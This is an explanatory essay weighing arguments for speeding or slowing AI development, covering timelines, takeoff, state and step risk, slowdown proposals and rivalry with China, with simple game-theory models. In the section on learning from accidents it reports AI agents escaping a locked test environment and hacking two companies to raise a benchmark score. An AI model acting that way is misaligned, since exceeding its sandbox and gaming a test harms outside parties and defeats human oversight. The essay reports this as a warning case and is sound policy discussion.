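# Reasons to hasten AI progress, and how they weigh against having less time

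## What hastening AI means, and where the arguments come from

Hastening AI, or accelerating it, means making AI of a given capability arrive earlier than it otherwise would. Examples include buying more computing power for a training run, publishing a better algorithm, and founding a company whose success draws investors into the field. Many people want AI sooner because they want its benefits and think its dangers are modest. A smaller group believes that advanced AI carries an existential risk, meaning a chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some of them have still argued for building it sooner.

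OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took roughly this position in public in 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it promised to "operate as if these risks are existential" while it went on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Critics suspected bad faith. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared OpenAI to an oil company that worries about the climate, keeps pumping, and promises to get everything right at some indefinite point in the future. A company that earns its money from AI has an obvious motive to believe that speed is safe, but that doesn't settle whether its arguments are sound. Outsiders have taken them seriously. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* was an attempt to understand OpenAI's view well enough to dispute it, and its writers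 found the case stronger than they had expected.

### Whether, when and who

People arguing about the speed of AI progress often confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether anyone should build such AI at all, whether it should arrive a year or so earlier or later, and whether one developer should speed up given what the others are doing.

The heads of the leading laboratories support building advanced AI, with conditions. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls a halt both infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. OpenAI stated its condition in *People must remain in control of the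 future* (November 2026), which is about superintelligence, AI much more capable than the best people in practically every field. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI would give up on superintelligence altogether if building it meant that people could no longer decide their own future.

Whether to build advanced AI and when to build it are separate questions. Someone can expect AI to be the best thing that ever happens and still want it a year later, if the extra year makes a good outcome more likely. Someone who wishes that nobody would ever build it may still prefer an early arrival under decent conditions to a late one under bad conditions, on the assumption that somebody will build it. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, noticed that most earlier research had tried to predict the arrival date,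 as if it were fixed, and that few people had asked which date would be best. He proposed comparing how much one more year of safety work would reduce the risk from AI with how much risk would accumulate from all other existential threats over the same year. Safety work here means research and institution-building meant to make advanced AI do what people intend, and to limit the harm if it does not. The test favors delay if the reduction is larger than the accumulated risk, and haste if it is smaller. It takes the reduction of existential risk as the only goal, so it leaves out, for instance, the people who die of disease during the wait.

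A single developer is in a different position, because no one firm controls the date. Suppose five companies run close together and one of them stops. The field may reach the same capability only a little later, but another company will get there first. A company can therefore want the whole field to go slower and itself to go faster without contradicting itself. Amodei acknowledges a tension, because a leading company can do more to pull its rivals toward better practices, but "being ahead also accelerates the field." A company that slows down alone also loses ground to its rivals. In November 2026, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

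Differential acceleration means speeding up some developers or technologies relative to others. An argument for it is not necessarily an argument for speeding up everything. If the goal is for a careful developer to hold the lead (the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability), slowing careless developers would work just as well, provided anyone could do it.

### Timelines and takeoff

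Two terms for speed in this debate refer to different periods. *Timelines* are how long it will be until AI matches people at nearly all mental work, and short timelines mean this will happen soon. *Takeoff* is the progress from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, which can take years (a slow takeoff) or weeks to months (a fast one). Short or long timelines can be combined with either a slow or a fast takeoff.

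| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timelines** | Little preparation before human-level AI, then years of working with very capable systems | Little time before human-level AI and little after it |
| **Long timelines** | The most time overall | Long preparation on weaker systems, then an abrupt climb |

Time before takeoff and time during it are useful for different things. Before takeoff, researchers can lay theoretical foundations, train newcomers and help write laws, but they have to work with systems weaker than the ones they fear. During takeoff, they can experiment on the dangerous systems themselves, and governments can react to accidents that everyone has seen, though by then companies and states will be under heavy pressure to continue.

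Based on the grid alone, anyone worried about safety would pick long timelines and a slow takeoff. A reason to prefer another cell would have to be that timelines affect takeoff speed, or that waiting has drawbacks of its own. In the 2023 statement (reposted as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest quadrant because he thinks an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely. The usual reason for expecting this is overhang, meaning unused capacity, mainly computing power, that developers could suddenly apply to AI. The more of it builds up before they learn to use it, the bigger the jump in capability when they do.

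In a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk publish, one participant tentatively ranked the opposite corner of the grid, long timelines with a *fast* takeoff, as safest. This person had two main fears. The first was that nobody would solve the technical problem of controlling AI in time, which argues for a longer wait. The second was that competition would push companies to release unsafe models, which a slow takeoff would give them years to do. Another participant replied that a slow takeoff also produces warning shots, meaning accidents small enough to survive and clear enough to persuade governments, and that these might relieve the pressure to rush. The two sides can therefore agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about which cell is safest, because they disagree about how companies and governments behave once takeoff has begun.

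### State risk and step risk

A second distinction concerns the dangers themselves. State risk is danger that builds up with the time spent in a vulnerable condition. The yearly chance of nuclear war is an example: each additional year in a world with large arsenals adds to the total. If the chance in any one year is *h* and stays constant, the chance of at least one such war in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.

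With an invented *h* of one in a thousand, that comes to about 1 percent after ten years and about 9.5 percent after a hundred.

Step risk is the danger that comes with making a transition, however long one waits before it. Building the first superintelligence is the standard example. A civilization that does it after five years and one that does it after fifty both go through the transition once, and waiting by itself makes the transition neither safer nor more dangerous, though what people do in the meantime can make a great difference. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* therefore finds no general presumption for or against postponing a step, whereas there is always some reason to get out of a risky state quickly.

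The distinction matters for hastening because superintelligence might end many of the state risks. In McAleese's account, total risk rises slowly while humanity waits, jumps when the first superintelligence arrives, and then probably stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because a superintelligence with the right goals prevents later ones. Delay prolongs the slow rise but gives researchers time to make the jump smaller. It may also mean that humanity goes through other risky steps, such as developing advanced synthetic biology, without a superintelligence to help.

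Whether state risks or step risks are larger is an empirical question. The EA Forum entry argues that most existential risk lies in transitions, because natural risks tend to be state risks, human-made risks tend to be step risks, and human-made risks are much greater. But these categories match only loosely (nuclear war, for example, is a human-made state risk), so the argument supports only a rough presumption.

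### From Bostrom to the 2023 debate

The vocabulary of states and steps comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on strategy. Bostrom conjectured that people will eventually develop every important basic capability that is possible, unless scientific effort effectively ceases. If so, nobody can keep a dangerous technology away forever, but people may still influence which technologies come first. He recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing the technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that lower it, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

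Under the heading "Preferred order of arrival", he then asked where superintelligence belongs in the sequence. One reason to place it early is that, according to Productivity Readers' chapter summary *Superintelligence* (2020), it could virtually eliminate the risks from nature by deploying countermeasures against asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. The same reasoning partly extends to other inventions. If superintelligence arrives before molecular nanotechnology, it could help people handle nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology that arrives first would give no comparable help with superintelligence.

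Bostrom nevertheless did not endorse haste. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of the chapter, he judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk from AI. He also thought faster hardware progress was probably undesirable, because it would bring machine intelligence sooner, let developers succeed by brute force with less understanding of what they had built, and leave a larger overhang. His verdict changes on the person-affecting view, which counts benefits and harms to existing people and gives no weight to bringing new people into being. Most people now alive will be dead within a century unless advanced technology saves them, so speed looks much better on this view. Bostrom took up this argument again in a 2026 paper.

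Overhang counted against haste in that chapter, but it counts in favor of haste in later arguments. The two uses are compatible because "hastening AI" can mean either making more chips, which enlarges the stock of computing power that a sudden breakthrough could draw on, or putting existing chips to use early, which uses up that stock.

By 2023, when chatbots had made the subject urgent, a LessWrong post titled "Are short timelines actually bad?" asked the question head-on. Its author was surprised at how little serious discussion he had seen, given that nearly everyone he talked to in the AI risk community assumed the answer was yes. He listed these reasons for accelerating:

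- *A race with China.* If the boom in language models had come ten years later, China might have been a bigger player, and coordination between countries seemed to him far harder than coordination within one.
- *A smoother takeoff.* Computing gets cheaper, data accumulates and designs improve, so the longer companies wait to spend enormous sums, the greater the overhang.
- *Keeping "the good guys" in the lead.* He thought it lucky that the dominant companies respected safety as much as they did, and he took Altman's public remark that the bad case is "lights out for all of us" as a sign of sincerity.
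- *Setting an example.* OpenAI's hesitation before releasing its GPT-4 model might make it easier to shame reckless competitors.

He weighed these against reasons to slow down. Much safety research did not need powerful systems. People trying to understand the inner workings of neural networks were still learning from models small enough to run on a laptop. Such research is also serial, since each result builds on the one before, so more researchers cannot fully make up for fewer years. Models at the level of GPT-3, released in 2020, already allowed useful experiments on deception, which weakened the claim that researchers had to wait for stronger ones. The safety field was growing by about 28 percent a year, on the estimate he cited, and needed time to keep growing, although he suspected that part of this growth came from the sense that AGI was near. Finally, he thought takeoff had already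 begun, which is a reason to slow down immediately if one wants a slow takeoff.

He would slow progress in 2023 if he could, but was less sure about stopping it completely for five years. He would probably not go back in time to prevent the founding of OpenAI and DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, because early spending may have made the takeoff slower. These views are consistent, since speeding up AI can help when it uses up an overhang long before AI becomes dangerous and do harm when it shortens the final period before that point. In the post, he gave no estimate of how large any of these effects is and described himself as confused about some of the main points.

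Readers found weaknesses in these arguments. One pointed out that the effect of "shorter timelines" depends on the baseline, since China's rise matters a great deal if AGI would otherwise be thirty years away, but less if it would be ten. The same reader thought that slowing AI right before it becomes very dangerous is worth much more than slowing it earlier. Another doubted the evidence about the good guys, because many safety-conscious employees had already left OpenAI and frank talk of catastrophe could help the company reassure those who stayed.

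### The situation in late 2026

The question has come up again because AI is advancing quickly while the companies that build it have begun to hold back some of their own work. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that the use of AI in Anthropic's own research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so the public has to take much of this on trust. Progress is uneven. METR's broader update of 20 November found exponential gains continuing on some tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's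 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that ability at real work is growing far more slowly than the benchmark charts suggest. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost." Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, announced a delay in model training and an experimental 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model in research on more capable successors. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller experiments continue. Amodei now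 wants the industry to slow down enough to steer safely, and OpenAI's CEO, Altman, who had favored short timelines in 2023, wrote the same day that he loves technological acceleration "but I love people more." Companies are still releasing new models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at the top of a widely cited ranking.

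## The case for more time

Hastening AI leaves people less time to make it safer, so haste is justified only if its benefits outweigh that loss. The size of the loss depends on what people would do with the time, because waiting alone doesn't change a step risk, the one-time risk of making a transition. The case for delay rests on safety research, training researchers, making laws and learning from accidents, all of which take calendar time that money can't fully replace.

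### What the time is for

Suppose a research program needs twenty researcher-years of work, including six year-long experiments that each depend on the result of the one before. It would take at least six years whether it had four researchers or a thousand. If dangerous AI arrived after five years, the program would not finish in time, however large its budget. In a real series of experiments, researchers might start by testing a method for detecting deception on a model they deliberately trained to deceive, then see how the method fails, fix it, and try again on the next generation of models.

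Somebody has to build that next generation first, which limits what waiting can achieve. Critics of pausing point out that before GPT-3, researchers had no general system to experiment on and worked on theory and toy problems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) likewise says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying the dangers of AI on the available models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight." On this view, extra time is much more valuable now than it was a few years ago.

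New researchers also take time to train, and the experienced researchers who teach them have less time for their own work. A rush of money in the final year therefore buys less than the same money spread over several years. If the field grows by 28 percent a year, the estimate from the 2023 debate, it doubles in about 2.8 years, so a three-year delay would roughly double the number of people working in it when the dangerous systems arrive. That growth might slow if a delay made the problem feel less urgent.

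Laws take even longer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts slow political institutions with AI models, which in four years went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. By the time a legislature passes a bill drafted for one generation of models, companies may already be selling a very different one. Treaties also require checking that other countries comply. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei proposes that companies agree on voluntary standards while lawmakers work.

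Accidents can teach people what theory missed, if there is time to act on the lesson. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, and that the industry might have to pace AI development so that society has time to "harden." The sponsors of three state AI laws called such behavior a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

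The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, with no worse aims but greater capabilities, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, companies have that long to work out why the agents behaved as they did and fix the cause. Faster progress shortens the time between a survivable failure and a catastrophic one of the same kind. Even a long interval won't help, though, if a system behaves well in every test and first fails when it can do great harm.

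### How much delay a small reduction in risk is worth

These activities may lower the risk only slightly, but Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that even a slight reduction would justify an enormous wait. His argument starts from what looks like a case for haste. He estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, if an advanced civilization settled it. He assumed about 10^13 stars, each with enough resources for 10^42 computer operations per second, and 10^17 operations per second to simulate one human mind. That is enough for 10^38 minds at once. If each life lasts a century, every second of delay loses very roughly 10^29 potential lives. If only biological humans count, with ten billion around each star, the loss is still more than 10^13 lives per second.

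Bostrom concludes that for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, making technology safe matters far more than advancing it quickly, because a delay loses only a tiny part of a future that could last billions of years, while extinction loses all of it. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

A simple model reproduces this figure. Let *P* be the probability that humanity survives to settle space and *T* the number of years that the settlement would last, and suppose that every year is equally valuable. The expected value is then *P* × *T*. A delay of *D* years that raises the probability by *d* changes it to (*P* + *d*) × (*T* − *D*), which is an improvement as long as

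*D* < *T* × *d* / (*P* + *d*).

If *T* is one billion years and *d* is 0.01, the limit is ten million years when the delay makes survival certain, and longer when it doesn't. By the same formula, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about one part in a billion.

This result requires giving people in the far future nearly the same weight as people today. Bostrom says his conclusion holds even if future goods are discounted somewhat, but the discount has to be very small. If value shrinks by 1 percent for each year in the future, and survival is already likely, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth about a year of delay. He gives speed more weight on the person-affecting view, as he does in his later book.

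The argument justifies delay if it lowers existential risk even very slightly, but it doesn't show that delay would lower the risk. By the same arithmetic, haste would be better if a year of waiting raised existential risk by more than one part in a billion, through a nuclear war or because a reckless developer took the lead. On Bostrom's premises, the cures and wealth that AI would bring a year earlier hardly matter compared with whether waiting raises or lowers the risk.

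### Whether anyone can slow AI down

Many people who feared extinction from AI dismissed slowing it down as hopeless. In a 2022 essay, the researcher Katja Grace accused them of a double standard for putting huge effort into the very hard problem of making a superintelligence safe while giving up on slowing AI at the first obstacle.

Grace pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies because of worries about safety or ethics. Public dislike has seriously impeded genetic engineering, and countries have coordinated on nuclear non-proliferation. Progress can also stall for much weaker reasons. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year around 1930. Penicillin is an imperfect precedent, since no industry was racing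 to make it. Grace also argued that a slowdown doesn't need a single agreement among all countries, because people may hold back separately for the same reasons and local rules may converge.

She then questioned whether AI development is really an arms race. In her model of an ordinary race, two players each decide whether to build weapons. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, so building is always the better choice. She changed the game by adding a 50 percent chance that everyone loses ten units if anyone builds. If the disaster doesn't happen, a player who built alone still takes ten units from the other. The first player's expected payoffs become:

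| | Other player builds | Other player refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **First player builds** | −6 | −1 |
| **First player refrains** | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by copying the other. With these payoffs, a player should build regardless of what the rival does if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, and refrain regardless if it is above 90 percent. Grace made up the numbers and noted that extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as the expense of building AI. If the loss is 90 units instead of 10, the lower threshold falls to 9 percent, but the upper one stays at 90 percent, because a player whose rival builds anyway faces the same danger either way. A worse catastrophe therefore makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to hold back alone. How much this helps in practice depends on whether rivals, especially China, would slow down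 too.

Rohin Shah, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, gave three reasons not to try to slow AI. First, computing power and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, and the larger overhang would make it easier for a future AI to take over if it were misaligned, meaning that its aims differed from what people intend. Second, if the public demanded limits on companies building AGI, the rules might bind the more careful firms, which have AGI safety teams, and miss those that claim to be making mere "tools." Third, he preferred to spend his own limited resources on techniques for making AI safe.

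In reply to the last point, Grace wrote that many people outside the small field of AI safety have a stake in the outcome and could work on slowing AI instead. She was undecided on the arguments for going fast early, calling them plausible but "also plausibly wrong." A slowdown that covered chips and algorithms as well as training runs would leave less overhang, though it would be much harder for governments to enforce. Her reply to the worry about careful developers is weaker. She expected even badly aimed regulation to slow AI, because obstructing a complicated activity takes less understanding than steering it, but a rule can slow the whole field and still favor its least careful members. Rules based on computing power or measured capability, regardless of what a company calls its product, would avoid the problem in Shah's example.

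Grace guessed that some effort to slow AI in the near term would be good, but she insisted only that people should stop rejecting the idea without examining it.

### The appeals of 2026

By 2026, many people building AI were among those asking for ways to slow it, though they didn't all want the same kind of slowdown. In a unilateral slowdown, one developer holds back while the others carry on. In a coordinated slowdown, the leading developers hold back together. A full halt stops work on more capable systems everywhere, either indefinitely or until some condition is met. An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, begins when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. That developer pauses certain work, other developers do the same, and they investigate the danger during the pause. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, is a major obstacle.

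The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprinted the text. The signatories ask the U.S. government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. They fear that such research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They want the option of taking more time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

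The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made it easier to sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao thinks survival depends on coordinating one. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, wants the ability to impose either a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban, while another OpenAI signatory opposes stopping. The signatures are therefore evidence of support for having the option, but little evidence of how many signatories would use it. By a count that thezvi quotes, the signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's and DeepMind's.

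Amodei signed the letter and went further in September, when he called for a slower pace immediately. His reasons were the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build its successors, which could make progress outrun human control. His plan has three parts:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Outside experts get employee-like access to each company, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
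- *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first part, which doesn't limit its speed. So in September Amodei was defending a coordinated slowdown while model training continued. He wants developers to use the time to run their operations more reliably, align models with human values, study what happens inside models (interpretability) and test them. He also wants the public to have longer to deliberate. He believes "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. In November, he proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds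 ever better AI without people. That month, Anthropic also slowed down briefly on its own, delaying training by six weeks.

Amodei's position invites suspicion because his company, Anthropic, gains from the race he wants to slow. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questions whether the industry should police itself. Doubts about letting companies set the pace are no reason to think the present pace is safe.

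Some critics think a slowdown is not enough. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, doubts that security measures or oversight could contain AI that improves itself, and thinks society should address that danger "by just not going there." Amodei rejects a halt, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Fear of rivals would then no longer be a reason to refuse, but thezvi suspects he still would. Supporters of a halt have drafted an international agreement to prevent superintelligence until people can develop it safely. They admit the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they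 expect a race to superintelligence to be more dangerous.

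## The case from rivalry with China

The most common objection to slowing AI down is that China would carry on. People draw two arguments for haste from this rivalry, one about how many parties would have to agree on safety and the other about who gets powerful AI first.

### Two arguments for haste

The older argument, familiar from the 2023 debate, is about coordination. If AI becomes dangerous while every serious developer is American, Congress can bind them all with one law that courts can enforce. If it becomes dangerous after China has caught up, the same restraint requires an agreement between two rival states that no court can enforce. Haste would bring the critical period forward to a time when restraint is easier to arrange, but this helps only if the American government would then impose it.

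The newer one, the racing argument, starts from the premise that China is already a rival. Its conclusion is that the United States must reach powerful AI first, because the winner will have power over everyone else. On this view, an early date matters only if it helps America get there before China.

The two arguments favor haste at different times. While China is far behind but gaining, the coordination argument favors hurrying, but under the racing argument the United States can take its time. Once China has nearly caught up, the racing argument becomes urgent and the coordination argument loses its force, because Beijing will have to be part of any agreement whether AI becomes dangerous this year or next. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, put the American lead at several months or more. With a lead that small, hurrying can't bring back a world in which only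 American developers matter. Anyone who accepted the coordination argument because they thought agreement was essential should now want negotiations with China.

### What the advocates of racing fear

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the racing argument before attacking it. It needs four assumptions:

- Somebody can build AGI soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its rivals don't will gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for enough superiority to dominate the world.
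- Every other country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
- Some other country is racing for it, or probably will.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake." His reason, quoted in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), is that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." He fears conquest, or submission under the threat of it. Later in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to acquire AGI. The U.S. government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and says it is imperative that the United States and its allies win.

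Those statements are mostly about winning, while the ones from 2026 give more detail about what an authoritarian government would do with a lead. Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January. Quartz quotes his estimate that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" and his suggestion that it might be described in a serious briefing as the gravest national security threat in a century. According to the critical essay *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, his fears include propaganda that manipulates people's behavior, billions of armed autonomous drones, and a global dictatorship that can see everything anyone does or says.

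Anthropic's paper followed in May. The company's main fear is automated repression. Dictators have always needed people to do their spying and policing, which limited what they could do, and AI may remove that limit. Anthropic also fears that AI could upset the military balance, because a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic also expects whoever leads in AI to set the rules and norms for how everyone develops it.

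The critical essay calls part of this reasoning strange. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression in China, and a government that mistreats its own citizens is not necessarily a threat to other countries. Anthropic does have evidence about China's conduct abroad, such as hacking and sales of surveillance technology to other autocrats. That evidence justifies concern about a Chinese lead, but it falls well short of showing that China would use that lead to rule the world.

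### Widening a lead without hastening anyone

Amodei also warns against racing, and ChinaTalk asked him in February 2025 how this fits with his hostility to China's AI ambitions. He answered that he worries about an *even* race. If the two countries are level at every stage, it will be rational for both to keep pushing, and nothing will stop them. He proposes to hold China back through export controls, which are legal limits on selling technology abroad.

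An example with invented dates shows how delaying a rival differs from hastening. Suppose an American company will reach some dangerous capability in January 2029 and a Chinese company in July, a six-month lead for America. If the American company spends more and arrives three months sooner, the world has three months less to prepare. The lead grows to nine months at most, and may grow less, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would probably speed up too. If export controls instead delay the Chinese company by a year, the lead grows to eighteen months and the capability still arrives in January. The American company could use some of that lead for safety work and still finish first.

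Chips are the main target of the controls. When the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American performance at a lower cost, many people took this as proof that the controls had failed, but Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that they had become even more important. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within America's control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's paper asks the government for help on several fronts:

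- *Chips and tools.* It wants stricter enforcement against smuggling, tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, and an end to Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centers. Current law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it.
- *Distillation.* Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American companies, collect the answers of their models and train their own models on them. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that this is illegal.
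- *Exports of American AI.* It wants the government to promote American chips and models around the world, so that Chinese suppliers can't gain a foothold.

With these measures, Anthropic thinks democracies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

The measures on chips and distillation slow China without directly speeding up anyone else, but American AI could advance a little faster if the chips that China can't buy go to American laboratories. Promoting exports can also speed up American AI, because foreign sales bring in money that American companies can spend on training. So someone who shares all of Anthropic's fears could consistently support tighter export controls and a slower pace at home. Amodei argued for both in 2026, though he counts export controls among the policies that keep options open but are not enough by themselves.

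The example leaves out how the follower might react to seeing the lead widen. Katzke and Futerman point out that Amodei wrote in 2024 of democracies using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991," the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Leaders in Beijing and Moscow could reasonably read this as a threat to their survival.

### Whether there is anything to win

The racing argument depends on a small difference in arrival dates having large and lasting consequences. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputed this in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023). He argued that the races for electricity, cars and computers had little effect on the balance of power. Edison, Benz and Ford got rich, but every developed country now has all three technologies. He considered nuclear weapons an exception because a country either has them or doesn't. Alexander thinks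 AI is usually more like the stealth bomber, because a country that is two years behind has somewhat worse AI and can catch up by stealing the technology.

He accepts two conditions under which AI would be a race. One is that unaligned AI could destroy humanity and somebody has worked out how to align it. The people with the solution should then reach the dangerous level of AI before people who don't care about alignment, although it would be better still if everyone adopted the solution. In 2023 he considered this case hypothetical because nobody knew how to align AI.

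The other condition is a very fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a country six months behind finds its rival with fusion power and starships. Alexander was skeptical that this could happen while computing power limited progress. He also thought that anyone who expects it should be terrified of it, because developers would have no chance to correct the AI between one level and the next. People who want to win the race therefore can't dismiss alignment by saying that AI is just another technology, because there is a race to win only if AI is more than that, and in that case alignment is the main problem.

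This works well against Aschenbrenner's version of the argument, which depends on a decisive advantage, but less well against Anthropic's. The company says that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest in which a lead is always useful. A few months' advantage in finding software vulnerabilities could matter a great deal in a crisis, and Alexander grants that AI might decide a badly timed war. AI's effect could also fall between that of a stealth bomber and an overnight takeoff, if AI that helps to build its successors turns a lead of months into a much larger one over a year or two. Anthropic expects something like this, and the use of AI in AI research has grown a lot since Alexander wrote.

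### When racing is the best choice

Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this is what makes racing for it so dangerous. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack its rival's data centers before the project is finished. If it can steal the technology, it has less reason to attack, but then the leader loses its lead. An AI that could defeat every army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and the sudden jump in capability that the advantage requires would leave little time to develop controls. If they kept control, a handful of people would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, which would endanger the democracy the race was meant to defend.

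Whether these dangers make restraint rational depends on the payoffs. The following model extends Katja Grace's arms-race game by letting either side win. Suppose winning is worth 10 points, losing costs 10, and a catastrophe costs each side 90, while nothing changes if nobody builds. A country that builds alone wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. With a 5 percent chance of catastrophe whenever anyone builds, the expected payoffs for the United States are:

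| | China builds | China refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **United States builds** | −4.5 | 5 |
| **United States refrains** | −14 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by building whatever China does, and vice versa, so both build and each gets −4.5. Both would do better if neither built, because each would get 0. They could agree not to build, but each would have an incentive to cheat, so the agreement would need penalties.

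With a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, the payoffs change:

| | China builds | China refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **United States builds** | −18 | −10 |
| **United States refrains** | −26 | 0 |

This is a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. The United States now does better by refraining if China refrains, but it should still build if it expects China to build. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do.

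The switch comes where the expected gain from building alone equals the expected loss. If winning is worth *W* and a catastrophe costs *D*, this happens when the chance of catastrophe is

*W* / (*W* + *D*),

or 10 percent in this example. A philosophy teacher who derived the formula in a 2026 essay on LessWrong noted that the threshold falls to 1 percent if catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good. It rises to 50 percent if the two are equal in size.

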